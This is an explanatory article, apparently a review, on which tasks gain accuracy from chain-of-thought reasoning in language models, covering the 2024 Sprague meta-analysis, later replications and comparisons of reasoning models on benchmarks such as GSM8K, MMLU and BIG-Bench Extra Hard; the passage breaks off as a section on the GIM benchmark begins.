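# Which Tasks Gain from Chain-of-Thought, and What the Pattern Shows about How It Works

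## What chain-of-thought is and why its uneven gains matter

Chain-of-thought is text that a language model writes before its answer, setting out steps or considerations that lead up to it. A direct answer has no such text before it. The gain from chain-of-thought is the model's accuracy with it minus its accuracy with a direct answer, in percentage points. Gains have been large in mathematics, logic and symbol manipulation and small in most tests of commonsense and language. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) documented this pattern in a meta-analysis of 110 papers.

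Written steps take time and cost money, so knowing which tasks gain from them helps anyone who runs a model decide when to use them. The pattern also bears on what the steps do. If they help mainly where there is a calculation to carry out, their role may be close to that of the figures a person jots down during long division. That would be a narrower role than the name "chain-of-thought" suggests, since thinking a question over ought to help with most hard questions.

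### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. To produce one token, the model runs all the text so far through its layers in order, which is called a forward pass. The number of layers is fixed, so a hard question gets the same number of sequential processing steps in one pass as an easy one. The new token is then added to the end of the text, and the next pass runs on the longer text.

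Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this cycle as a recurrence. Let $S_0$ be the user's input, $M$ one run of the network, and $\oplus$ the operation of joining a token to the end of a sequence. Then

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Nothing passes from one cycle to the next except the tokens. (In practice the software caches some of the network's internal values to save time, but the cache holds nothing that the network could not work out again from the tokens.)

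Their analogy is a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered the room. Between resets, they can read the board and add one word. Writing down partial results would help them. But they might also do several sums in their head and write only the last, or use private abbreviations, so an onlooker could easily misread the board.

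A model that answers directly in one token must compute the answer in a single forward pass. With chain-of-thought, later passes can use the tokens that earlier passes produced. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes this as adding depth in proportion to the number of steps.

### Scratchpads, worked examples and "Let's think step by step"

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained models to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the scratchpad records that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and that the sum is 86. The training problems had up to eight digits. On problems with nine and ten digits, models trained without the scratchpad failed completely, while among models trained with it, larger ones did better. The scratchpad also helped a 137-billion-parameter model that had not been trained to use one.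 When shown four example problems, it evaluated polynomials correctly 20.1% of the time with a scratchpad and 8.8% without.

Nye and colleagues gave several reasons to expect this. With a scratchpad, a model can keep processing for as long as the problem requires. It can also store intermediate state in the text and look back at it, instead of holding everything in its internal activations. And because it must commit to a definite symbol at each step, small numerical errors are less likely to build up. The first two reasons have since become separate explanations of chain-of-thought, and much of the later argument is about which of them accounts for the gains.

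Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the name in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They got the same behaviour from ordinary models without extra training by putting a few solved problems in the prompt, each with its working written out (Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of three, so 5 + 6 = 11). The model then imitated the format on a new problem. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy more than doubled for the largest models. But the gains were uneven. They were negative or very small on single-step arithmetic problems and minimal on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, although scores on other commonsense tests in the study improved.

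Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, also dropped the solved problems. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and used a second prompt to extract the final answer from its text. Their main model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that is now long obsolete, but the results already show the general pattern of later findings.

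| Task | Direct answer (%) | Chain-of-thought (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 17.7 | 78.7 | +61.0 |
| Joining the last letters of four words | 0.2 | 57.6 | +57.4 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 | +30.3 |
| Tracking three shuffled objects | 31.3 | 52.4 | +21.1 |
| SingleEq (easier arithmetic) | 74.6 | 78.0 | +3.4 |
| AddSub (easier arithmetic) | 72.2 | 69.6 | −2.6 |
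| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 | 64.6 | −4.2 |

A measured gain from chain-of-thought can mislead if the score for direct answers is unreliable. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, Kojima and colleagues measured 12.7% for direct answers and 54.8% with chain-of-thought, an apparent gain of 42 points. But 12.7% is far worse than guessing, so the low score probably reflects answers in the wrong form more than incorrect ones. The gain disappeared when they changed the wording that asked for the answer, with direct answers scoring 54.3% and chain-of-thought 52.3%.

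### Reasoning models, and thinking on and off

In all this work, the reasoning steps came from a prompt or from a small amount of training on a particular task. Reasoning models, by contrast, are trained to write long reasoning before they answer, usually by reinforcement learning, which lets a model make many attempts and strengthens whatever led to a reward. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) traces the development of these models from OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek-R1, which brought the method to models with public weights. According to *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026), R1's training rewarded correct final answers. Levy and colleagues point out that such training puts no particular constraint on the reasoning text, as long as the text helps the model reach the answer.

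Some of these models have a thinking switch, which controls whether they write reasoning text before answering. *HRBench* (2026) defines a thinking mode more generally, as a control on how many tokens the model may use for reasoning, which can be an on-off choice or a budget between zero and some maximum. The switch appeals to researchers because it lets them compare the same model with and without thinking.

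Turning thinking off does not always make a model answer directly. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, wrote in each setting. On competition mathematics problems from the 2024 AIME, it averaged 16,466 tokens per answer with thinking on and 12,506 with thinking off, with accuracies of 68% and 23% respectively. The 45-point difference therefore compares long reasoning with somewhat shorter reasoning, and it may well understate the gain over an immediate answer. On MATH500, a broader set of mathematics problems, the model still averaged 1,583 tokens with thinking off.

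This comparison is no longer possible with the strongest commercial models. As of November 2026, Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models on which users cannot turn thinking off, and OpenAI rejects requests to run GPT-6.2 Astra without reasoning. Neither company shows users the raw reasoning text; Anthropic provides a summary at most. Studies of the newest models therefore tend to use those with public weights. *SyntaxBench* (2026), for instance, ran Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B with and without reasoning.

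### A problem with an equation and a question without one

In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says that 48 people came to a concert, but Kelly says that Courtney overstated the number by 20%. If Kelly is right, how many people came?

Call the true number x. Courtney's figure is 120% of it, so 1.2x = 48, and x = 48 / 1.2 = 40. Solving the problem takes planning and execution. Planning is setting the problem up in formal terms, here as the equation 1.2x = 48. Execution is carrying out the resulting steps, here a division. Sprague and colleagues write planning as a function $f$ that turns a question $q$ into a formal expression $f(q)$, and execution as a solver that takes the expression and returns the answer, $\text{solve}(f(q))$. The solver can be the language model itself or an outside program such as a Python interpreter.

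Planning and execution can fail separately. Models often plan this problem wrongly by taking 20% off Courtney's figure, which gives 48 − 9.6 = 38.4. The subtraction is correct, so the error is in the plan. *ReaLM* (2025) includes a chain-of-thought with this mistake among several that correctly divide by 1.2. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), where copies of a model read and answer one another's solutions, one copy set up 1.2x = 48 and got 40, then changed its answer to 38.4 after reading another copy's subtraction. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) shows an attempt that reaches 38.4 and stops after noting that a number of people cannot be a decimal, along with a corrected attempt that reaches 48 = 1.2x.

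The concert problem is a symbolic task, meaning one that maps naturally onto an agreed formal system such as arithmetic or logic. A question from CommonsenseQA that is not symbolic asks at what point along a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. The natural answer is a waterfall. You could write the question out in predicate logic or simulate the physics, but neither is the agreed way to solve it. Sprague and colleagues treat the distinction as a matter of degree. A murder mystery in one of their test sets follows a formal rule (whoever had motive, means and opportunity is the murderer), but deciding whether a character had a motive takes ordinary judgement about people.

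Execution produces information that later steps need. An intermediate result is a value worked out on the way to an answer and used later, such as the 9.6 in the mistaken solution. State is broader and includes all the information a process must carry forward to continue correctly. Halfway through 29 + 57, the state is the digit already found, the carry, and the place reached in the sum. In a puzzle where several people take turns either flipping a coin or leaving it alone, the state is which side is up and whose turn comes next; who flipped it earlier no longer matters. The river question has hardly any state, since a model that has the right association can answer in a word.

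### Three views of why the steps help

On the stored-state view, written steps help because they hold intermediate results and state for later forward passes to use. The text has to contain what the next step needs, but it doesn't have to show how the model worked anything out.

On the added-computation view, extra tokens help because they let the network do more processing before it answers, and the content of those tokens makes little or no difference.

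On the deliberation view, written steps help because the model considers the reasons for and against different options. The steps work as an argument, so an objection raised halfway through can change the answer.

Descriptions of the technique often fail to separate these explanations. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scratchpad as a working memory whose contents later steps reuse, which is close to pure stored state. Anthropic describes Claude as checking intermediate results, trying approaches and dropping those that fail, while OpenAI writes that reasoning tokens help a model plan and "inspect alternatives". Wei and colleagues left open whether the network was "reasoning" at all. Reading a single transcript does not show which explanation is right either. In the attempt that stopped at 38.4, later passes could use the figure on the page, the extra text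 allowed extra processing, and the remark about decimals reads like a reason for doubting the plan.

Gains across many tasks are more informative, because the views predict gains on different tasks. If the steps serve as storage, gains should be large where each step uses the result of the one before, and should grow with the number of such steps. They should be small on the river question, where there is almost nothing to store. Within a symbolic task, the steps should help mostly with execution. A model that already has the right equations for a long problem should still do badly if it must answer immediately.

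On the added-computation view, chain-of-thought should help with any question that needs more processing than one pass provides, whether the question involves arithmetic or common sense. Meaningless filler text in place of the reasoning should also help about as much as real steps of the same length, and this can be tested directly.

Deliberation should help when several answers look plausible and reasons can decide between them. Many questions about people, law or everyday life are like that, but a long multiplication leaves little to deliberate about once it is set up. In the concert problem, deliberation would help most with the plan, because choosing between 48 × 0.8 and 48 / 1.2 means weighing two readings of "overstated by 20%". Sprague and colleagues therefore challenge this view by asking why the benefits go to symbolic questions if any question could in theory benefit from deliberation.

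Small gains can have more mundane causes, though. A model that already answers nearly every question correctly has no room to improve, however useful its written steps are. Accuracy is also a coarse measure of reasoning. When Kojima and colleagues read the chains their model had written for CommonsenseQA, where its score had fallen, they found many that were logically correct or contained only mistakes a person could understand. In one of their printed examples, the model failed to narrow its answer to a single option.

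## Which tasks gained from prompted chain-of-thought in the 2024 meta-analysis

The early studies each tested a few models on a few tasks. By 2024, many papers had used chain-of-thought and reported a direct-answer score alongside it, often only as a baseline for another experiment. Sprague and colleagues collected these pairs of scores in a literature review, then ran their own tests. They released the work in September 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, cites it as evidence of which tasks benefit.

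### The literature review

Sprague and colleagues began with 4,642 papers from the 2024 meetings of ICLR and two language-processing conferences, EACL and NAACL. Of these, 516 mentioned chain-of-thought at least twice. They kept 110 that reported results for the same model on the same dataset with and without written steps, which gave 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets.

The meta-analysis excluded models trained specifically for chain-of-thought, systems that used outside tools, and methods that generate several chains and vote on the answer. When a paper had tried several prompts, the meta-analysis used the best score for each method, so that a badly worded direct prompt was less likely to inflate the gain.

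They then sorted the tasks into 14 categories by reading descriptions of them, without considering how well models had done. The symbolic category included tasks a computer program could solve, such as sorting words, finding the shortest path through a graph, or tracking a coin through a series of flips. Mathematics and logical reasoning were separate categories.

The mean gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Average accuracy across those three categories rose from 45.5% to 56.9%. Average accuracy across the other categories, including commonsense, reading comprehension, translation and text classification, rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

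The 1,218 comparisons are not independent, since each paper contributed about 11 on average, and comparisons from the same paper often share models and prompts. Researchers may also be more likely to publish a comparison in which chain-of-thought did well, but that bias would tend to raise the gains in every category, so it can't easily explain why so many stayed near zero. A more serious worry is that worked solutions may be easier to write for arithmetic than for everyday judgement, which could have given the mathematical tasks better prompts. Tests that used generic instructions instead of worked solutions reduce that worry.

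### Twenty datasets and fourteen models

Sprague and colleagues tested 14 models on 20 datasets. The models ranged from Llama 2 7B, a small and already dated model from Meta, to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the best at the time. Each model answered the questions twice, once when told to reason step by step and once when told to answer immediately.

The models followed these instructions. On GSM8K, GPT-4o's answer began after an average of 28 characters in the direct condition and 1,035 in the chain-of-thought condition. This makes the comparison cleaner than one that turns a model's thinking mode on and off.

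With chain-of-thought prompting, average accuracy across the models rose from 22.6% to 50.2% on the mathematical datasets and from 45.2% to 56.1% on the symbolic ones. Accuracy on tests of knowledge rose from 73.3% to 77.5%. It rose from 58.3% to 60.3% on "soft reasoning", the study's name for tasks such as murder mysteries that require several inferences in ordinary language, and from 74.8% to 75.7% on commonsense.

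Individual datasets vary more than these averages suggest. The means below are calculated from the published scores for all 14 models, with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Dataset | What it tests | Mean gain (points) | Lowest and highest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | 52 | 22.7 to 67.2 |
| GSM8K-Hard | The same problems with larger numbers | 31 | 4.9 to 43.4 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 28 | 0.2 to 45.3 |
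| BIG-Bench Hard | A mixed set, classed as symbolic | 15 | −2.1 to 28.0 |
| MMLU Pro | Harder exam questions in many subjects | 10 | 0.3 to 19.7 |
| FOLIO | Formal logic stated in sentences | 7 | −0.5 to 17.2 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions needing several facts | 4 | −2.7 to 10.3 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 3 | 0.2 to 5.1 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical knowledge | 0 | −5.2 to 4.5 |
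| MuSiQue | Questions that chain several facts | −1 | −12.7 to 4.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | −1 | −6.4 to 1.6 |
| SIQA | Social situations | −1 | −4.6 to 2.4 |

Sprague and colleagues highlight a gain of 66.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, from 18.5% to 85.4%, and one of 41.6 points for Llama 3.1 70B on MATH, from 22.8% to 64.4%. Their full results contain slightly larger gains, 67.2 points for Qwen 2 7B on GSM8K and 45.3 for GPT-4o Mini on MATH. Llama 2 7B gained only 0.2 points on MATH. It solved about 4% of the problems with or without chain-of-thought, so written steps were of little use to a model that could not do the mathematics.

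Sprague and colleagues tried four common phrasings of the chain-of-thought instruction on seven datasets with Llama 3.1 8B and got similar results with each. Adding solved examples to the prompt also barely changed which datasets benefited.

#### Small gains, chance and unreadable answers

A gain of two or three points may be luck. To check, Sprague and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions in the 13 commonsense, knowledge and soft-reasoning datasets and looked at whether the gain held up. They kept each model's answers to each question with and without chain-of-thought together. With 14 models, this made 182 tests, so at the usual threshold of 5%, about nine would look significant even if chain-of-thought did nothing. They therefore divided the threshold by the number of tests (a Bonferroni correction), which lowered it to 0.00027.

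The gain passed this threshold in 59 of the 182 tests, 26 of which were on MMLU or MMLU Pro. StrategyQA showed a consistent benefit for ten models, and MuSR, which includes the murder mysteries, showed one for six. Such a strict threshold misses small but real gains, so the remaining tests don't establish that the gain was zero.

Some of the small differences probably come from failures in extracting the answers, not from reasoning. A program extracted the final answer from each response, and it sometimes failed. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the two largest gains were 10.7 points for GPT-4o Mini and 8.6 for Qwen 2 7B. The program could not read 10.0% and 10.7% of their direct answers, respectively, but it failed on less than 1% of the answers that followed written steps. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1 8B appeared to lose 6.4 points from reasoning, but the program could not read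 8.6% of its reasoned answers, compared with 1.1% of its direct ones. Errors of this size hardly matter next to a gain of 52 points, but they are as large as most of the effects on commonsense, so the exact figures there, and even their signs, deserve little weight.

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that Sprague and colleagues classed as mathematical, is uninformative for another reason. Every model scored between 18% and 28% both with and without chain-of-thought, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so the mean gain of about zero doesn't show whether written steps help.

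### The equals sign in MMLU

MMLU covers everything from elementary mathematics to professional law, so its small average gain could mean that most questions gained a little or that a few gained a lot. To find out, Sprague and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in the questions and in the models' reasoning to identify the questions on which chain-of-thought turned a wrong answer into a right one. The results led them to check for an equals sign, and that check alone worked as well as the whole classifier.

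About a tenth of MMLU questions had an equals sign in the question or the model's response. GPT-4o gained 4.2 points on MMLU with chain-of-thought, and these questions accounted for 2.4 of them. It therefore gained about 23 points on questions with an equals sign and 2 points on the rest. On MMLU Pro, where 44% of questions had an equals sign in the question or response, the gains were about 39 points and 1 point.

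Questions with an equals sign accounted for a median of about 62% of the gain on MMLU across the 14 models, but the share varied widely. It was 94% for Llama 3.1 70B, whose whole gain was only 1.9 points. It was 58% for GPT-4o, 29% for Mistral 7B and 10% for Llama 2 7B. The best-known figure from the analysis, as much as 95%, is near the top of this range, but *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) repeats it as the figure for MMLU in general. The shares on MMLU Pro were higher and more consistent, mostly above 80%.

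Sorting questions by whether the response contains an equals sign also complicates the result, because the equals sign is partly a product of the reasoning whose benefit is being measured. For example, if a model works out how to calculate a company's tax bill, it writes an equation, usually gets the answer right, and the question counts as one with an equals sign. If it misses the calculation and writes about tax law instead, the same question goes into the other group. The sorting therefore partly selects cases in which the model attempted a calculation, and it probably exaggerates the contrast between the two kinds of question. It also can't be used to decide in advance when to ask for reasoning, because it depends on the response.

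Results by subject avoid this problem, since whoever compiled the test assigned the subjects beforehand. They show the same pattern. With chain-of-thought, Llama 3.1 8B went from 46.8% to 88.4% on elementary mathematics. On MMLU Pro, Llama 3.1 70B eliminated the largest share of its errors in mathematics, business and chemistry, and many of the business questions involve calculations about money. Medical genetics on MMLU is an apparent exception. The same model removed 57% of its errors there, but that was a rise from 93 to 97 on only 100 questions.

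### Number of steps and difficulty of steps

Mathematics problems usually have several steps, and the steps are usually hard to do in one go. The results so far don't separate these two properties, but some less typical datasets do.

Chain-of-thought lowered scores on MuSiQue by about one point on average, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 69.0% to 56.3%. MuSiQue's "multi-hop" questions require many easy steps. To name the capital of the country whose scientist discovered penicillin, for example, a model must identify the scientist, then the country, then the capital. The lack of a clear gain on such questions suggests that the number of steps does not determine how much chain-of-thought helps.

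StrategyQA has a similar structure but did gain, by about four points on average. Most of that came from the weaker models. Mistral 7B gained 10.3 points, while GPT-4o lost 1.0 and GPT-4o Mini lost 2.3. Sprague and colleagues note that StrategyQA was designed to reward breaking questions into parts. They think the gain was small because the steps are easy and mostly consist of recalling a fact and comparing it with another.

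GSM8K-Hard puts larger numbers into GSM8K problems, so the steps stay the same but each becomes harder. GPT-4o's direct score fell from 58.8% on the original to 26.0% on the harder version, and its score with chain-of-thought fell from 95.8% to 60.3%. Its gain from chain-of-thought therefore changed little, from 37 points to 34, while the gain over all the models shrank from 52 points to 31. Harder steps don't necessarily make writing them out more useful. The written steps have to break the work into pieces the model can do reliably, and multiplying two long numbers may still be too large a piece.

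The three parts of MuSR show how much the gain from chain-of-thought depends on the details of the task. In the murder mysteries, the judgements about means, motive and opportunity are informal, but there are several for each suspect and the answer depends on all of them. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 87.6% with chain-of-thought. Its gain was similar on the object-placement stories, from 45.3% to 67.6%, where the answer depends on where people believe things are after others have moved them.

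On the third part, in which a model assigns people to jobs, most models gained nothing from chain-of-thought without a solved example in the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped from 55.2% to 48.8%. With an example, it scored 54.4% answering directly and 90.0% with chain-of-thought, and Llama 3.1 70B went from 63.6% to 89.2%. Sprague and colleagues think the example clarified the final step, which the instructions had left unclear. Some models lost accuracy even with the example; Qwen 2 72B went from 66.4% to 56.0%. But the gains for Gemini and Llama mean that a model may gain little on a complicated task because it doesn't know how to carry out the procedure, rather than because written steps wouldn't help.

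Moral Scenarios, one of MMLU's 57 subjects, gained from chain-of-thought even though its questions are about right and wrong. Each question describes two actions, such as wearing a fake moustache to a costume party and watering a neighbour's lawn for pay. The model must judge whether each is clearly wrong, then choose the letter for the right pair of verdicts, such as "Not wrong, Wrong". The judgements are easy on their own, but it is harder to make two, keep both and convert them into a letter. Corey Morris, who studied this format, found that Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash did far better on one scenario at a time than on two together, and suggested that choosing the letter acts almost as a second reasoning step. Chain-of-thought can help simply because the model writes down both verdicts, so the gain is weak evidence about whether written steps improve moral judgement.

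Moral Scenarios has only two judgements and no arithmetic, so difficulty of execution has to include combining results as well as performing each operation. On that reading, the case fits the stored-state view well. MuSiQue fits less well, because its later steps also need intermediate results, yet writing those results down brought no average benefit. The view can still be right if the models could already make such short connections without writing them down, but the accuracy scores alone don't show that they could.

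Written reasoning can also look careful but contain errors in execution. One set of questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, consists of scheduling puzzles with strict rules. Solving them requires tracking a good deal of state, but chain-of-thought raised accuracy only from 28.7% to 32.6% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 30.0% to 37.8% for GPT-4o, where guessing would score 20%. In one puzzle, six students give reports over three days, and neither Olivia nor Robert may speak in the afternoon. Llama 3.1 70B copied out this rule and checked all five proposed schedules, but it wrote that a schedule with Robert on Monday afternoon broke no condition directly. The only fault it listed was George's absence, which the rules allowed. The mistake did no harm here because the correct schedule was the only one for which the model recorded no fault, but it might have on a puzzle with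 closer alternatives.

In other tasks, chain-of-thought can lower accuracy. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng et al., 2025) found that it did worse than direct answers when models had to learn a pattern from examples in the prompt. The paper attributes this to models being poor at inferring the pattern explicitly. Their weak inferences added noise to the answer, and their implicit grasp of the pattern only partly made up for it.

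### The study's limits and a repeat in 2026

The two conditions in all these tests used very different amounts of computation, so the benchmark gains alone do not distinguish the stored-state view from the added-computation view. Sprague and colleagues ran a separate experiment on planning and execution, which gives more direct evidence about what the steps contribute.

The models all dated from 2024 or earlier and none was a reasoning model, so the results show how the prompt affected ordinary models and may not apply to models trained to reason. The tests also included very little long-horizon planning, in which a model must choose a long series of actions to reach a goal. Sprague and colleagues acknowledge that symbolic reasoning helps considerably with such planning, and say they left it out partly because other researchers had already debated it at length.

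Another possible problem is contamination, meaning that the models may have seen some test questions and answers in training. A memorised answer helps most when a model has to respond at once, so contamination would make the gains from chain-of-thought look smaller than they are. This could explain some of the near-zero gains on old, widely copied multiple-choice sets. Sprague and colleagues reply that they included small models, which have less capacity to memorise, that some of their datasets were new, and that direct-answer scores on GSM8K-Hard were too low for memorisation to have had much effect.

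In August 2026, Kurtulush published a smaller preregistered study, whose hypotheses were made public before most of the data came in. It tested three open models from 2024 (Qwen 2.5 in two sizes and Llama 3.1 8B) and strictly limited the length of direct answers. On GSM8K, MMLU and ARC Challenge, the limit was 32 tokens for direct answers and 2,048 with chain-of-thought.

The results were close to those of 2024. The mean gain was 60.6 points on GSM8K, 60.5 on MATH, 3.2 on MMLU and 1.4 on ARC Challenge. The MMLU gain matches the average over the 14 models in the earlier study. Written steps did not harm performance on MMLU or ARC Challenge in any of the six cases, though Kurtulush had expected they might. One model answered almost 95% of the ARC Challenge questions correctly without reasoning, so Kurtulush warns that contamination may explain the lack of a gain there.

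Results on programming were less consistent. On HumanEval, where a model writes short Python functions, chain-of-thought raised the larger Qwen model's score by 23.2 points and Llama's by 9.1, but lowered the smaller Qwen model's by 28.7. Kurtulush attributes this to model size, but that is open to doubt because the smaller Qwen model beat the larger one with direct answers, 74.4% to 62.2%, which suggests that something other than ability affected the scores. A "direct" answer is also unusual in programming, because the function itself is a written series of steps, and the limit had to be 256 tokens to leave room for it.

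### The shrinking value of the prompt

By 2025, asking a model to think step by step often changed little, because many models did so anyway. In a Wharton School report, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested how much the request still helped. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Eight models answered every question 25 times under each of three conditions. One prompt told the model to answer directly without explanation or thinking, another told it to think step by step, and the third didn't specify how to respond.

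Five of the models in the Wharton tests were not reasoning models. Compared with direct answers, the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest gain, 4.4 points for GPT-4o Mini, was not statistically significant. Four of the five models had also been in the 2024 tests, where GPQA showed no gain and scores were at the level of guessing. The Wharton results are a good reason to disregard that earlier finding of no gain on GPQA.

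Step-by-step prompting can make a model less consistent, which average accuracy doesn't show. Meincke and colleagues asked each question 25 times and also counted the questions that a model got right every time. By that measure, the step-by-step prompt improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 10.1 points and made no significant difference to GPT-4o, but it hurt the other three models. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 17.2 points, or 34 of the 198 questions. The researchers' explanation is that written reasoning varies between attempts, so it occasionally leads a model to a wrong answer on a question it would otherwise get right.

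The all-or-nothing measure magnifies such slips, because a model that is right 97% of the time on a question has less than an even chance of being right 25 times in a row. The slips would matter a good deal to someone who runs the same check thousands of times and needs it never to fail, but much less to someone who asks a hard question once.

The third condition explains most of the report's title. Meincke and colleagues found that many recent models already wrote out some reasoning without being asked, so asking them to do it had little effect. Telling them to answer directly could even hurt performance, because it suppressed reasoning they would otherwise have done. A comparison between "think step by step" and no instruction measures only what the instruction adds to the model's usual behaviour, so the declining value of the prompt doesn't mean that written steps had stopped helping.

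The same caution applies to the three reasoning models, which reason before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. The step-by-step instruction raised average accuracy by 2.9 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 3.1 points for o4-mini, but lowered it by 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each response took about 10 to 20 seconds longer, an increase of 20% to 80%.

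## Whether the pattern holds for models trained to reason

The 2024 tests measured how much ordinary models gain when a prompt asks them for written steps. Reasoning models write far longer text, and their training may have taught them to use written steps in ways that prompting doesn't bring out, such as checking an answer or abandoning a bad start. If so, questions about people and everyday life might gain as much as mathematics does, and the small gains on those questions in 2024 would reflect the limits of prompting.

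### Three ways to measure the gain

Some researchers compare a model trained to reason with one that wasn't, such as OpenAI's o3-mini with GPT-4o. Published scores make this easy, but the two models usually also differ in size, age and training data. Others switch thinking on and off in a single model, but the model may still write out steps with thinking off, as Qwen3-4B did. A third group raises a model's thinking budget, which compares some reasoning with more. If the first few hundred tokens bring most of the benefit on a task, a comparison of low and high budgets will show little of it.

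Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) encountered the problem with comparing two models in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*. They studied conversations in which a person seeks emotional support. A language model scored the replies from 1 to 10 on several qualities, including "advice restraint", which means not rushing to advise someone who wants to be heard. On restraint, three reasoning models scored lower than ordinary models from the same companies. The gap was 2.21 points between o3 and GPT-5.4, 1.92 between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and 2.74 between two small GLM models. They at first concluded that reasoning harms restraint.

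They then switched thinking on and off in 11 models, with 24 to 27 matched scenarios for each. Restraint rose significantly in three models, by as much as 1.51 points in Qwen3.5-27B, and did not fall significantly in any. The pooled change was +0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to +0.57, so they withdrew the earlier conclusion.

The switch test could not include o3 or DeepSeek-R1, which always reason, so it doesn't establish what caused those gaps. But successive models from one company can differ by nearly as much for other reasons. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 1.71 points above GPT-5. Advice restraint is also about manner and has no correct answer to check, so the result is little evidence about accuracy. It is still good reason to distrust a gap between two models unless a comparison within a single model supports it.

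### From GPT-4o to o3-mini on 23 tasks

By early 2025 the best models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, the mixed set of tasks on which prompted chain-of-thought had raised scores by 15 points in 2024. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) replaced each of the original 23 tasks with a harder one that required a similar skill. They kept raising the difficulty until two Google models, one of them a reasoning model, scored below 70%. They then compared GPT-4o with o3-mini at its high reasoning setting. The table shows a selection of the tasks.

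| Task | GPT-4o (%) | o3-mini (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting one kind of object in a very long list | 6.5 | 90.0 | +83.5 |
| Finding meeting times across several calendars | 0.0 | 68.5 | +68.5 |
| Arithmetic with newly defined operations | 5.5 | 73.0 | +67.5 |
| Tracking objects whose properties keep changing | 0.0 | 56.5 | +56.5 |
| Sorting words by an altered alphabet, or finding errors in a sort | 22.0 | 77.5 | +55.5 |
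| Tracking people who swap partners | 14.0 | 49.5 | +35.5 |
| Choosing films that a group would like | 61.0 | 84.0 | +23.0 |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 51.7 | 58.3 | +6.6 |
| Compound questions about sport | 25.0 | 26.5 | +1.5 |
| Inferring the rules of an unfamiliar language | 15.5 | 17.0 | +1.5 |
| Judging causes | 54.0 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Picking the funniest cartoon caption | 23.0 | 16.0 | −7.0 |
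| Detecting sarcasm in three replies | 38.5 | 24.0 | −14.5 |

Kazemi and colleagues conclude that counting, planning, arithmetic, and data structures and algorithms gained most, while commonsense, humour, sarcasm and causation gained least. This is close to the 2024 pattern. A lack of room to improve can't explain the smallest gains, because both models got about half or more of the questions in those categories wrong. However, the highest achievable score may be lower for humour and sarcasm than for arithmetic, since people disagree about which caption is funniest.

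Two tasks fit the pattern less well. Choosing films takes knowledge and a sense of people's tastes, but it gained 23 points. Inferring the rules of an unfamiliar language looks like a formal puzzle, but it gained almost nothing. Zheng and colleagues similarly found that prompted chain-of-thought does badly when a model must learn a pattern from examples. However, the score on another task of this kind, which asks for the order of adjectives in an invented variant of English, rose from 7.5% to 32.0%.

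Some of these differences may have nothing to do with reasoning, because the comparison is between two different models, so it helps to look at another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, on the same tasks. R1 also did very well at counting objects (76.5%), but it scored zero on the calendars and on the objects with changing properties, and 6.0% on the swapped partners, which is worse than GPT-4o. Kazemi and colleagues found that when models scored below chance, they had mostly run out of usable output length and begun to produce degenerate text. The size of the gain on a long tracking task therefore depends heavily on which reasoning model a study picks. The lack of a gain on the softer tasks is more consistent. R1 scored 28.5% on sarcasm, 20.0% on captions and 54.5% on causes, and it also never beat GPT-4o by more than half a point on these tasks.

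Gemini 2.0 Flash, which like GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, wrote responses about seven times as long as it had on the older tasks, so the table does not compare reasoning models with direct answers. The differences are probably closer to what trained reasoning adds to ordinary written working.

### Raising the thinking budget in GIM

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) applies the budget method to a wide range of problems. The Meta researchers released the test in May 2026 and revised it in August. Eleven models attempted its 820 expert-written problems at several thinking levels.

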